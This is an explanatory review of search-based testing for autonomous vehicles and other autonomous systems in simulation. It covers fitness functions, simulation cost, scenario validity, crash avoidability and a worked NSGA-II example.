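# Model-guided search for test scenarios in autonomous systems, and surrogate models that cut simulation cost

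## Testing in simulation and why each run is expensive

Autonomous systems are machines that sense their surroundings and act on them without a human operator, such as self-driving cars, drones, mobile robots and satellites that control their own orientation. Engineers test them largely in simulators, which are programs that compute how a vehicle and its surroundings move. More detailed simulators also compute what the vehicle's cameras and other sensors would register. Testing an emergency brake on a real road would mean putting someone in front of a moving car, whereas a simulator can repeat the same encounter hundreds of times without hurting anybody.

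Each simulation run takes between seconds and more than an hour, and there are far too many possible encounters to simulate them all. Search-based testing treats the choice of what to run as an optimisation problem, in which an algorithm uses the results of earlier runs to pick later ones and moves towards encounters that bring the system closer to failure. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have combined this search with surrogate models, which are usually learned from earlier runs and predict a simulation's result with less computation. These predictions can replace some runs, but a wrong one can hide a failure.

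### From scenario to verdict

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a car with automatic emergency braking drives on a straight road and a pedestrian crosses in front of it. Three numbers define the test: the speed the car tries to hold, the pedestrian's speed, and the trigger distance, which is how far away the car is when the pedestrian starts to cross. The driving software is the system under test. Each setting of the three numbers is a scenario, and all the settings within the chosen ranges make up the search space.

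During a run, the driving software and the simulator interact in a loop, which Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) describe in *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization*. The simulator computes sensor data, such as a dashboard camera image, from the current state of the scene. The driving software takes in that data and returns commands for steering, acceleration and braking. The simulator applies the commands, moves the car and other road users forward by a fraction of a second, and computes the next image from the new state. Every decision therefore changes what the software receives next. If the car brakes slightly late, it is slightly closer to the pedestrian in the next image, and small errors like this can add up to a collision that a test on a fixed set of recorded images would never show.

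Each simulation run produces a trace. *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks*, by Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, tests a camera system that warns drivers about pedestrians. The traces record the positions of the car and pedestrian at every time step, whether they collided, and whether the system detected the pedestrian.

Fitness functions turn the trace into numbers that express how close the run came to a failure. The braking example has two, both to be minimised:

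- f₁ is the smallest distance between car and pedestrian at any moment of the run.
- f₂ is the smallest time to collision. At each moment, the time to collision is how long the car would need to hit the pedestrian if both kept their current speed and path; f₂ is the lowest value it reaches.

The oracle classifies the run as a pass or a fail. In *SimFusion*, the braking car fails if it comes within one metre of the pedestrian while still moving. The oracle alone gives a search too little guidance. A run in which the car stays six metres away and one in which it stays 1.4 metres away both pass, and only the fitness value shows that the second is the better place to look further.

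It is hard to guess which settings are dangerous. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and a pedestrian three metres to the side of its centreline starts to cross when the car is 30 metres away (the trigger distance). Without braking, the car arrives after about 2.2 seconds. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second has by then covered three metres and is directly in front of the car. At 0.5 metres per second the pedestrian has not yet reached the car's path, and at three metres per second they have already left it. The dangerous walking speeds are therefore in the middle of the range, and they change with the car's speed and the trigger distance. The braking software changes them again, in ways that can only be found by running the simulation.

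### A testing problem, defined

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, define a search-based testing problem as a tuple P = (T, D, F, O):

- T is the system under test, here the driving software with its emergency brake.
- D ⊆ ℝⁿ is the search space. Each point x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is one scenario; in the braking example n = 3.
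- F: D → ℝᵐ gives every scenario its m fitness values, F(x) = (f₁(x), …, fₘ(x)). Here m = 2.
- O: ℝᵐ → {0, 1} is the oracle, which returns 1 for a failure.

In this definition the oracle depends only on the fitness values, but in practice it can depend on other data. The one-metre rule, for example, also uses the car's speed, which neither f₁ nor f₂ contains, so the verdict has to be determined from the trace.

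With a single requirement, one number can serve as both fitness and oracle. Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, work with a signed distance: negative when the system violates the requirement, zero or positive when it satisfies it, and further from zero the clearer the case. Their example is a satellite whose orientation must stay within two degrees of its target for 24 hours. The smallest value of 2 − error(t) over the day has the right properties. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would score a well-pointed satellite as a failure.)

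### The search loop

Most methods in this field are variations on one loop, and the braking example can illustrate one pass through it. The details come from *SimFusion*, which uses a population of 20 scenarios and a three-hour budget.

The algorithm first samples 20 scenarios using Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into 20 slices and draws one value from each. The samples therefore cover the full range of car speeds and trigger distances. The algorithm then simulates all 20 scenarios and computes f₁ and f₂ from each trace.

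Next it selects parents in small tournaments, drawing a few scenarios at random and keeping the fittest. Crossover mixes two parents. If one has the car at 50 km/h with a trigger distance of 30 metres and the other has 40 km/h and 22 metres, a child might get 48 km/h and 23 metres. Mutation then slightly changes single values, for example from 23 metres to 21. The algorithm discards any child that repeats an earlier scenario, then simulates and scores the rest.

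The algorithm ranks the old and new scenarios together and keeps the best in an archive, which carries over to the next round. With two objectives, it ranks them by dominance, meaning one scenario ranks above another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. The algorithm then breeds the next 20 scenarios from the archive and repeats the process until time runs out. It outputs every scenario, from any round, that the oracle marked as a failure.

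Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues ran this loop with the detailed simulator CARLA alone and completed an average of 360 runs in three hours, or 18 rounds of 20. About 76 of the runs were failures. Simulation took up nearly all of the three hours, and most of that time went to scenarios that passed.

### Fidelity

How long a run takes depends partly on how much of the world the simulator computes. Fidelity is how accurately the simulator reproduces sensing, vehicle motion and the behaviour of the surroundings. A high-fidelity simulator has detailed physics and realistic sensor input. In the CARLA version of the braking test, simulated laser pulses bounce off the pedestrian, the software has to recognise a person in the returning points, and the car moves as a rigid body with mass. A low-fidelity simulator simplifies physics, perception or both. The fast version of the same test gives the software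 the pedestrian's true position and moves the car using a "bicycle model", which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel and calculates its path from speed and steering angle.

Sorokin and colleagues measured about 16 seconds per braking test in the fast simulator, including the overhead of the search, and 30 in CARLA, a smaller saving than one might expect. The gap was wider for a highway lane change, which took about 80 seconds in the fast simulator and 320 in BeamNG, a simulator that also computes how a car's body deforms.

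Using a faster model or a different simulator can change whether a scenario passes or fails. A spurious failure is one that doesn't recur in the reference simulator, the one whose results the tester has decided to trust. A missed failure is a scenario that passes in the faster model or other simulator but would have failed in the reference simulator. Spurious failures waste time, but a rerun exposes them. Missed failures are worse because nobody has a reason to run those scenarios again.

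Testers choose which simulator to treat as the reference, and more detail does not always settle which one is right. In their study of simulator ensembles, Sorokin and colleagues tested the same lane-keeping network on the same 70-metre road with three bends in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. The researchers treat all three simulators as black boxes and assume nothing about which is closest to a real road.

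### What a run costs

Published run times differ by a factor of more than 200. In 2016, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues measured an average of two minutes per run, ranging from 1.2 to 3.4, for the pedestrian-warning system in the commercial simulator PreScan. Ul Haq and colleagues needed five to ten minutes to simulate one scenario in CARLA with Pylot, a driving stack built from several neural networks. One run of the satellite model of Menghi and colleagues takes about 84 minutes.

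The reasons that runs take so long differ too. The satellite model runs about 17 times faster than real time, but a test has to cover a full day of behaviour. Driving tests simulate a much shorter period, but each second of it is slow to compute. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) compares two PreScan studies that both simulated ten seconds of driving. A run took 19 seconds for a valet-parking system and 1.2 minutes for an emergency-braking system.

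The system under test also affects how long a run takes. According to *CARLA-GS* (2026), a CARLA run with a simple feedback controller usually takes less than a minute. Pylot's runs took five to ten minutes, but the scenarios and computers also differed, so the software doesn't account for the whole gap. Large models add more time. Pal (2026), in *Patronus*, ran a driving model with ten billion parameters on a single consumer graphics card, where one call took between 8.4 and 24 seconds, with a median of about 11. Pal lets the model work in the background while the car keeps driving. If a tester instead paused the simulation for each answer, five calls at the median would add about 55 seconds to the time spent simulating physics.

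A thousand runs is a realistic unit for comparing simulation times. Nejati and colleagues allowed each search in their parking study 300 minutes, enough for about a thousand simulations, and the earlier braking study took 24 hours to run a similar number. The table assumes that runs are done one after another on one machine.

| System and simulator | Source | One run | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
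| Valet parking, PreScan | Nejati and colleagues | 19 s | 5.3 hours |
| Emergency braking, CARLA | Sorokin and colleagues, *SimFusion* | 30 s | 8.4 hours |
| Pedestrian warning, PreScan | Ben Abdessalem and colleagues | 2 min | 33 hours |
| Highway lane change, BeamNG | Sorokin and colleagues, *SimFusion* | 320 s | 3.7 days |
| Pylot, CARLA | Ul Haq and colleagues | 5–10 min | 3.5–6.9 days |
| Satellite, 24 simulated hours | Menghi and colleagues | 84 min | 58 days |

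A thousand runs cover the braking example with a grid of ten values for each of its three parameters. The pedestrian-warning test has five parameters (car speed, pedestrian speed, the pedestrian's direction and two coordinates for the starting point), so ten values for each would need 100,000 runs, or about 139 days at two minutes per run. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues considered 150 minutes a practical budget, which is enough for about 75 runs.

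Simulation time remains a problem even with a lighter simulator. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) describes a tool that generates scenarios from formal specifications and runs them in CommonRoad, a lightweight simulator. Simulation took the largest share of the time for every specification but one, which required the planner to work out a long sequence of manoeuvres with two consecutive lane changes.

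Long simulation times also limit how well researchers can evaluate their own methods. Because the search is random, a fair comparison has to repeat it many times. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran each of three algorithms 40 times for 150 minutes, a total of 300 hours. Menghi and colleagues estimated that their full set of experiments would take around 50 years on the satellite model. They ran most of them on five small, fast models instead and conjectured that the comparison would give the same result on slow ones, but they could not check this. Much of the evidence that such methods save simulation time comes from systems that were already quick to simulate.

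Researchers use four kinds of model to make better use of simulation runs. A model of the scenario space describes which settings are valid, so the search doesn't spend runs on invalid scenarios, such as a "straight" road that starts on a curve. A surrogate model predicts the outcome of a scenario, so the search can skip some simulations. A classifier trained on earlier runs identifies the regions of the search space where failures occur, and the search concentrates there. An agreement model estimates whether a fast simulator would reach the same verdict as a detailed one, and the search uses the detailed simulator when the two would probably disagree.

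## Describing the scenario space so that generated tests are valid

A search algorithm can vary only the scenario properties that a tester has specified. Before the first run, the tester therefore writes a domain model, which lists the things a test can contain, their properties, and the values those properties may take. The model determines how many scenarios there are to search and which failures the search can never find.

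### The domain model of a pedestrian-warning system

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues wrote a domain model for PeVi, the camera system that warns drivers about pedestrians, with the help of an expert at their partner company. Wind and road friction also affect how a car moves, but the testing budget was small, so they kept only what the expert considered essential. That left seven kinds of input:

- the light intensity of the scene
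- the weather, which can be normal, foggy, rainy or snowy
- the road, which can be straight, curved or ramped
- roadside objects, meaning trees and parked cars
- the camera's field of view
- the car's initial speed
- the pedestrian's initial position, orientation and speed.

Each scenario has one car and one pedestrian, and both keep a constant speed. The expert suggested these simplifications.

The search varied only the last two kinds of input, because of a limit in the simulator, PreScan. A program could change the car and the pedestrian from one run to the next, but someone had to set everything else by hand in the user interface. Five numbers remained:

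| Number | Range |
|---|---|
| Car speed | 3.5 to 90 km/h |
| Pedestrian's starting distance ahead of the car | 20 to 85 m |
| Pedestrian's starting distance to the side | 2 to 15 m |
| Pedestrian's orientation | 40° to 160° |
| Pedestrian speed | 3.5 to 18 km/h |

A later study of an emergency-braking system, which Nejati and colleagues summarise, varied the weather and the shape of the road in its search, as well as the car and the pedestrian. Some of these inputs apply only when others take certain values. For example, a curve radius applies only to a curved road, and a level of precipitation only to rain or snow. A domain model can express these dependencies, for instance by attaching the radius to the curved road, but a plain list of ranges cannot.

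Nejati and colleagues searched over only three variables in their valet-parking study: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, and how long the pedestrian waits before starting to run. They left out weather and road shape because neither matters much in a car park. They also left out the pedestrian's position and orientation because another object hides the pedestrian at the start, so the test depends on when the pedestrian appears.

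### Keeping the search inside the model

Sorokin and colleagues distinguish the search space D from the feasible set X ⊆ D, the scenarios that satisfy a list of equalities and inequalities. Crossover and mutation can produce scenarios outside X, which testers can handle in several ways.

For PeVi, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used clamping, which sets any child's value that falls outside its allowed range to the nearest limit. This takes almost no time and keeps every child usable, but values pile up at the limits. For example, if a parent has a car speed of 85 km/h and mutation adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 km/h, about 31% of the mutated children would exceed the maximum of 90 km/h, and clamping would set them all to exactly 90. Clamping also handles each number separately, so it cannot enforce a rule that connects several of them, such as one that forbids a pedestrian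 to start inside a parked car.

Rejection, which throws away a child that breaks a rule and draws another, works for any rule that a program can check. Checking geometry takes far less time than a simulation, but the number of attempts grows as valid scenarios become rarer. If a randomly placed vehicle has a 90% chance of not overlapping anything, and the placements are independent, ten vehicles all fit about 35% of the time, so the algorithm needs about three attempts per scenario. With 30 vehicles it needs about 24.

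*Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) leaves part of the validity check to the simulator. When CARLA cannot run a scenario, for instance because two objects overlap, its fitness stays undefined and the search ignores it from then on.

Repair changes an invalid scenario into a valid one. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model proposes variations on a scenario that exposed a known bug. These can contain impossible coordinates or vehicles in implausible places, so a rule-based program fits them to the required format, fills in the route and places the vehicles. Because the repaired scenario may no longer test the same thing, the tool checks before simulating that the route still passes through the area relevant to the original failure. For example, if the bug involved a red light, the route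 must still include a junction with traffic lights.

With a penalty, an invalid scenario stays in the population but gets a bad fitness value. The road generator AmbieGen (Humeniuk, Antoniol and Khomh, 2022), which achieved the highest final score in a tool competition, gives a fitness of zero to any road that leaves the map, turns too sharply or crosses itself. The algorithm never has to redraw a child, but invalid roads take up places in the population. They also all score the same, so the search cannot favour roads that are nearly valid over those that are far from valid. A graded penalty would separate them, but the tester would have to decide how a metre outside the map compares with a metre closer to the edge of the lane.

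The last option is a generator that can only build valid objects. It cannot build anything its designer did not foresee, and its definition of "valid" may be weaker than the tester assumed. Both problems appear in work on generated roads.

### Generating roads

A test for lane-keeping software consists mostly of a road for the car to follow. Gambi, Müller and Fraser (2019), in *Automatically Testing Self-Driving Cars with Search-based Procedural Content Generation*, generated test roads with a technique that video games use to create landscapes. On two driving systems, their tool, AsFault, caused up to twice as many lane departures as random testing.

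Müller's master's thesis describes a generator that builds each road as a chain of segments, such as a straight followed by a left turn. Each lane in a segment is a pair of lines that stay the same distance apart. The network has to fit inside a fixed boundary, and roads that meet must cross cleanly. Because the drivable surface has no gaps, there is always a way to the goal that stays in the lane, and Müller concludes that leaving the lane is always the car's fault. This holds only if the bends are wide enough for the car to turn. Crossover and mutation can still produce invalid networks. When they produce too few valid children, the algorithm carries tests over from the current generation, so part of a round goes to roads it has already tested.

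Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, describe a road by control points along its centre line. Their tool, DeepJanus, joins the points with Catmull-Rom splines, smooth curves that pass through every point. A starting road has ten control points, each 25 metres from the one before. Mutation moves one of them. A valid road must start and end at different points, fit inside a square of fixed size, and not cross itself. If a mutation breaks any of these rules, DeepJanus mutates again until the road is valid.

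DeepJanus searches for what Riccio and Tonella call the frontier of behaviours: pairs of similar roads where the car stays in its lane on one and leaves it on the other. It scores each road by the car's smallest margin,

min(w/2 − d),

where w is the width of the lane and d is the car's distance from the lane's centre. In a four-metre lane, a car that drifts at most 1.7 metres from the centre has a margin of 0.3, and one that drifts 2.2 metres has a margin of −0.2 and has left the lane. DeepJanus multiplies the margins of the two roads and minimises the product. The product is negative only if the car fails on exactly one of the roads, and DeepJanus then gives the pair the best possible score, −1. If the car fails on both, the product is positive again and the pair does not count. A second fitness function rewards pairs whose two roads are close to each other and far from the pairs already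 in the archive.

To examine the frontier, Riccio and Tonella trained a lane-keeping network twice, once on a varied set of roads and once on a single wave-shaped road, and ran DeepJanus ten times on each version. They then checked the roads where the car left its lane against US highway design guidelines, which recommend a curve radius of at least 47 feet (14.3 metres) at the car's speed of 15 mph (24 km/h).

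| Network | Failing roads within the guideline | Failing roads that are too sharp |
|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 1 | 141 |
| Poorly trained | 56 | 173 |

The single valid road for the well-trained network met the guideline by about 11 centimetres. Riccio and Tonella treat this as a good result, since a system that fails only on invalid roads has passed the test. A tester looking for faults to fix would find it less useful, because 314 of the 371 failing roads (85%) break the guideline. None of the three construction rules limits how sharply a road may bend, so DeepJanus could build roads that the simulator could run but a highway engineer would not approve.

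A road that breaks the guideline can still be drivable. On the sharp roads found for the well-trained network, the tightest bend had an average radius of 37 feet (11.4 metres). At 24 km/h, the sideways acceleration v²/r is about 4 m/s², which is uncomfortable but well within the grip of ordinary tyres on dry asphalt. Hairpins and car-park ramps can be this tight.

The roads show that validity covers three separate questions: whether the simulator can build the scenario, whether it could happen, and whether a competent driver could have avoided the crash. A pedestrian who starts inside a parked car fails at the building stage. A child who runs out five metres in front of a fast car is easy to build and could certainly happen, but no driver could stop in time. (Sorokin and colleagues use "valid" in yet another sense, for failures that recur in other simulators.)

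### Whether the scenario could happen

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 starts from accident reports, because a scenario close to a real crash is likely to be possible. *Txt2Sce* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to extract the details of a crash from a report, then writes them to a file in OpenSCENARIO, a standard format that several simulators can read. A program checks the file against the format's rules, which catches a missing speed but not a car on the wrong side of the road. The researchers therefore simulated each starting scenario and compared the vehicles, positions and order of events with the report. Three researchers also reviewed each scenario with a checklist and corrected the language model's misreadings by hand. This manual work is practical for a small set of starting scenarios, but not for every scenario that a search generates from them.

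A scenario language can apply the same constraints to the variations. In Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes, a tester can write that a car starts somewhere in a given lane at a speed within a given range, and the program samples concrete scenarios that meet those conditions. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) converts crash reports into such programs. The programs vary the starting positions, speeds and surroundings but keep the facts of the crash fixed, so if a car ran a red light before the reported collision, it does so in every variation. The tests are plausible because they stay close to reported crashes, but for the same reason they are unlikely to include a new kind of crash.

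Other researchers train a model on recorded traffic and use it to generate scenarios. According to the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), many measure realism by comparing generated with recorded driving, for example by the distance between trajectories or the distributions of speed, acceleration and time to collision. These measures are awkward for failure searches because dangerous encounters are rare in recorded traffic, so a useful set of tests should differ from it.

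*Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that realistic output is not enough. An expert can read the rules of a hand-written scenario model to see what it assumes, but can inspect much less of a learned generator. Testers therefore also need evidence that they can steer the generator towards particular variations and that a real vehicle could follow the paths it produces. A path may look like ordinary driving but require a car to turn faster than its tyres allow.

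### Whether a competent driver could have avoided the crash

Search algorithms are good at finding crashes that nobody could have prevented, because those crashes often score best. PeVi's ranges allow such a crash. A car at 90 km/h covers 20 metres in 0.8 seconds. If a pedestrian starts 20 metres ahead and two metres to the side, and walks towards the car's path at 1.5 metres per second, they are in front of the bumper when the car arrives. No driver can react to a warning in that time. Such a run scores well on all three of PeVi's fitness functions, which measure the distance to the car, the distance to the warning area and the time to collision. If the camera misses the pedestrian, that is still a fault in the camera system, but the crash itself is not evidence of that fault.

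A poorly chosen fitness function can cause the same problem even if every range is sensible. Suppose the car in the earlier braking example (50 km/h, a trigger distance of 30 metres, a pedestrian three metres to the side) is 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long and does not brake. Its front passes the pedestrian's line after 2.16 seconds and its rear after 2.48. A pedestrian walking at 0.9 metres per second walks into the car's door after 2.33 seconds. The smallest distance between car and pedestrian is zero, so f₁ gives this run the best possible score, although braking harder would not be the obvious remedy.

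Nejati and colleagues dealt with this in their parking study by measuring the distance to the front of the car instead. In the example, the pedestrian is still about 16 centimetres from the car's path when the front passes. The run no longer has the best score, and the search can improve on it by making the pedestrian walk slightly faster, until the front of the car hits them. Side collisions can still appear in the population, but they score worse than frontal ones.

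Many tools for testing lane keeping measure how far the car strays from the centre of its lane, but a car can move towards the edge of the lane while taking a bend correctly. Blattner, Birchler and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* that this distance is a poor fitness function because it can rate normal cornering as a near-failure.

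*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a systematic review, found that most of the studies it covered did not check whether a crash was avoidable. One exception searched specifically for collisions that the car could almost have avoided.

Later work uses explicit rules. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, have two language models choose positions and speeds for other vehicles around the car under test. They examine the two seconds before each collision. They call the collision avoidable if, at any moment in that window, the car had at least five metres of free space to the side, or if the clear distance ahead was greater than

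d = v²/(2a) + 1.5 metres,

where v is the car's speed and a is a braking deceleration of 6.5 m/s². At 50 km/h this distance is 16.3 metres. A car that keeps that speed is 27.8 metres from the point of impact two seconds earlier, so hitting a stationary obstacle counts as avoidable. For a stationary obstacle, the rule gives the same answer up to about 91 km/h.

The avoidable share of collisions ranged from about 24% to 84%, depending on the generation method and the driving software. The policy for the car's speed also mattered. With the same method and software, about 40% of collisions were avoidable under one policy and 80% under another, a difference that a raw count of crashes would not have shown. Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and describe the measure as weak evidence that a crash exposes a correctable weakness.

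Their rule also ignores whether the danger was visible. If a child runs out from behind a van onto a road that was clear two seconds earlier, the crash would count as avoidable. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) instead counts a collision as avoidable if both the camera and the laser scanner detected the other road user in at least 90% of the last 60 frames (three seconds), and excludes all other collisions from its analysis. If that detection depends on the car's own recognition software, the rule has a serious gap, because it would exclude crashes in which the car failed to recognise a pedestrian.

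A third approach compares the automated car with a human driver. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses a computer model of a skilled and attentive driver to estimate whether such a driver would have prevented the collision. The result depends strongly on which driver model the tester picks. It also depends on whether the comparison covers a whole category of scenarios or each scenario separately. An automated car can match the human's overall collision rate across a category and still crash in particular situations that the human would handle safely, so a search for individual failures needs the comparison for each scenario.

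### What a narrow model leaves out

Each added input makes the space harder to search. Yousefizadeh and colleagues describe each moving object in CARLA with eight numbers (its type, three coordinates, three angles and its speed), compared with four for the pedestrian in PeVi. Ten vehicles and pedestrians therefore add 80 numbers, before counting the weather or the route. Yousefizadeh and colleagues limit each value to a realistic range, which testers can change, and give positions relative to the car under test, so that a scenario still makes sense when the car starts somewhere else. They also split the search into two populations that evolve separately, because they think an ordinary evolutionary algorithm would probably struggle with so many dimensions.

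A small model avoids that problem, but a search that finds no failures supports a claim only about the scenarios in the model. PeVi's pedestrian cannot stop halfway across the road, and no second pedestrian can hide behind the first. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues note that the intensity and direction of light may affect detection, but they could not search over light because of PreScan's limits. DeepJanus tests one plain asphalt road in clear weather, and Müller's roads are flat, with one lane in each direction. A lane-keeping system could pass both sets of tests and still fail on a hill or in fog.

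Testers can extend the model with real data. *Automated testing for self-driving cars using real-world roads*, a student thesis, feeds road shapes from Google Maps into a multi-objective search. In both set-ups tested, this kind of search found more failures with real roads than with random ones, but processing the complex real roads added a large overhead.

Some omissions from a scenario space concern behaviour, and adding more road shapes would not fix them. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a self-driving car avoids a car that follows a fixed script. When self-driving software controls both cars, with the same starting points and destinations, they collide because each reacts to the other. Most test generators use scripted traffic, so this crash lies outside their search space. The paper's search method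 places several self-driving cars on the road and checks each placement before simulating it. Every car must have a possible starting position and speed, a safe distance from the others, and a reachable goal far enough away to make the test interesting.

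## Searching for failures under several objectives

A scenario model determines which tests a search can build, and fitness functions rank those tests. Most driving tests use several fitness functions because a run can be dangerous in different ways. The car may come close to a pedestrian, have a short time to collision, or still be moving fast at the closest point. These measures often rank runs differently. For example, creeping to within half a metre of someone is worse on distance than passing three metres away at 60 km/h, but better on speed.

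### Why the values stay separate

A tester could add the values into one score, but would first have to decide how many metres of distance should count as much as one second. Suppose three runs have the following smallest distances and smallest times to collision, where lower values are more dangerous: a (1 m, 4 s), c (4 m, 1 s) and d (1.6 m, 1.7 s). Adding the raw numbers makes d the most dangerous, with 3.3 against 5 for the other two. If the simulator records distance in centimetres, the same runs score 104 for a, 161.7 for d and 401 for c, which makes a the most dangerous. If each second counts as five metres, c is the most dangerous.

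Some scenarios never rank first under a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose the search has found only a and c, and then finds a run with 2.8 metres and 2.8 seconds. This run beats a only if a second counts for more than 1.5 metres, and beats c only if a second counts for less than about 0.67 metres. No weight meets both conditions, so a search on the weighted sum would always prefer a or c.

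The tool in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (2022) combines a fitness function that a program derives from the requirement with one that an engineer writes, and a parameter sets the balance between them. Changing the parameter changed the share of runs that found a failure in 34 of 39 test problems. The difference between the best and worst settings ranged from 2 to 62 percentage points and averaged 23.6.

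Ben Abdessalem and colleagues had another reason to treat distance and time as separate objectives when testing the pedestrian-warning system PeVi. Engineers want to see how critical factors combine, for example when a pedestrian is at the edge of the camera's view. Searching on separate objectives returns several tests that are dangerous in different ways, instead of the single best test returned by a search on one score.

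### NSGA-II step by step

Dominance, the ranking rule in the basic search loop, needs no weights. In symbols, if the search minimises every objective, scenario p dominates scenario q when

fᵢ(p) ≤ fᵢ(q) for every objective i, and fᵢ(p) < fᵢ(q) for at least one.

The Pareto front is the set of scenarios that no other scenario dominates. Switching from metres to centimetres does not change the front, because dominance compares distances only with distances and times only with times.

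The most common algorithm built on this idea in driving tests is NSGA-II, the second version of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm, from 2002. Suppose its archive has room for three scenarios and holds a, b and c, and the last round of breeding produced d, e and f. NSGA-II simulates the three new scenarios and pools all six.

| Scenario | Distance (m) | Time to collision (s) | Scenarios that dominate it | Front |
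|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (archive) | 1 | 4 | none | 1 |
| b (archive) | 2 | 2 | d | 2 |
| c (archive) | 4 | 1 | none | 1 |
| d (new) | 1.6 | 1.7 | none | 1 |
| e (new) | 5 | 5 | a, b, c, d, f | 4 |
| f (new) | 3.1 | 2.8 | b, d | 3 |

**Non-dominated sorting** divides the pool into successive fronts. Nothing dominates a, c or d, so they form the first front. The algorithm sets them aside and repeats the comparison on the rest. Once d is removed, nothing dominates b, which forms the second front alone. Then f forms the third and e the fourth. The algorithm adds whole fronts to the archive in order until it is full, so the new archive is a, c and d.

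**Crowding distance** decides which scenarios to keep when a front is too large for the remaining places. Suppose the pool also contained g (1.2 m, 3.6 s), which nothing dominates. The first front would then have four members for three places. The algorithm sorts them by distance (a, g, d, c) and gives the two ends an infinite crowding distance, so they always stay. Every other member gets the gap between its two neighbours on each objective, divided by the front's full range on that objective, and summed:

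- for g, (1.6 − 1)/3 + (4 − 1.7)/3 ≈ 0.97
- for d, (4 − 1.2)/3 + (3.6 − 1)/3 = 1.8.

The algorithm drops g because it is close to its neighbours and adds little variety.

**Selection** uses tournaments between two randomly drawn scenarios. The scenario on the better front wins, and if both are on the same front, the one with the larger crowding distance wins. In the original example, all three members are on the first front, so a and c, at the ends, both beat d. Scenario d, the most balanced, becomes a parent only if it is drawn for both places in a tournament.

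**Crossover** in the PeVi study places two children symmetrically around the parents' average, a method called simulated binary crossover. For parent values p₁ and p₂ the children are

½[(1 + β)p₁ + (1 − β)p₂] and ½[(1 − β)p₁ + (1 + β)p₂].

The spread β depends on a random number u between 0 and 1 and on a setting η. For u up to 0.5, β = (2u)^(1/(η+1)), which puts the children between the parents. For larger u, β = (1/(2 − 2u))^(1/(η+1)), which puts them slightly outside. With parents at 50 and 40 km/h and u = 0.2, the study's value of η = 20 gives children at 49.8 and 40.2 km/h, while η = 2 would give 48.7 and 41.3 km/h. A high η therefore keeps new scenarios close to ones that have already scored well.

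A common guideline for **mutation** is to change each value with a probability of one over the number of values. For PeVi's five numbers, that means one change per child on average. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues instead used a probability of 0.5, because more exploration had worked better in small trials. They also used a population of only ten, so that a budget of about 75 runs would still allow about seven rounds.

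NSGA-II had to simulate all three new scenarios in the example, although only d entered the archive. Scenario e was worse than everything else on both objectives, and the algorithm could not know this until the run had finished. (Searches that rank scenarios by predicted values can skip some of these runs.)

Keeping objectives separate helps most when the Pareto front is broad. *TESTNAV* (2026) describes a search for combinations of input distortions that hurt a system's performance while staying close to the original input. On a problem with a broad front, a search using NSGA-II's selection rules found the front's members sooner than the alternatives. It scored 0.704 on a summary measure of how early a search finds them, compared with 0.557 for a greedy search on a single score and 0.510 for random search.

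### Measuring a front

Hypervolume is one of two common measures for comparing the fronts that different algorithms produce. It is the size of the region that a front dominates, up to a reference point that the tester chooses. With two objectives, this region is an area. With a reference point of (6 m, 6 s), the old archive a, b, c covers 20 units and the new archive a, c, d covers 10 + 10.12 + 1.4 = 21.52, so the round improved the front.

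Generational distance is the average distance from each scenario on the front to the nearest scenario on the best possible front. Researchers rarely know the best possible front, so they usually pool everything their algorithms found and use the non-dominated scenarios instead. If a, c and d are that reference, the old archive has a generational distance of 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17, because a and c are on the reference front and b is 0.5 from d. The calculation mixes metres and seconds, so testers should rescale the objectives first.

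The two measures can rank fronts differently. A front consisting of d alone has a perfect generational distance of 0, but its hypervolume is only 18.92, less than that of the old archive. Hypervolume can also fall during a search, as Ben Abdessalem and colleagues saw in their PeVi runs. They attributed this to crowding distance, which sometimes favours an isolated scenario over one in a crowded area that is slightly closer to the reference front. Both measures use only fitness values, so neither shows how many failures a search has found.

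### One target for each requirement

Dominance becomes less useful as the number of objectives grows. For two random scenarios with m independent objectives and no ties, the chance that one dominates the other is 2^(1−m). That is 50% with two objectives, 25% with three and about 0.2% with ten. With ten objectives, almost every scenario would be on the first front, so selection would depend almost entirely on crowding distance.

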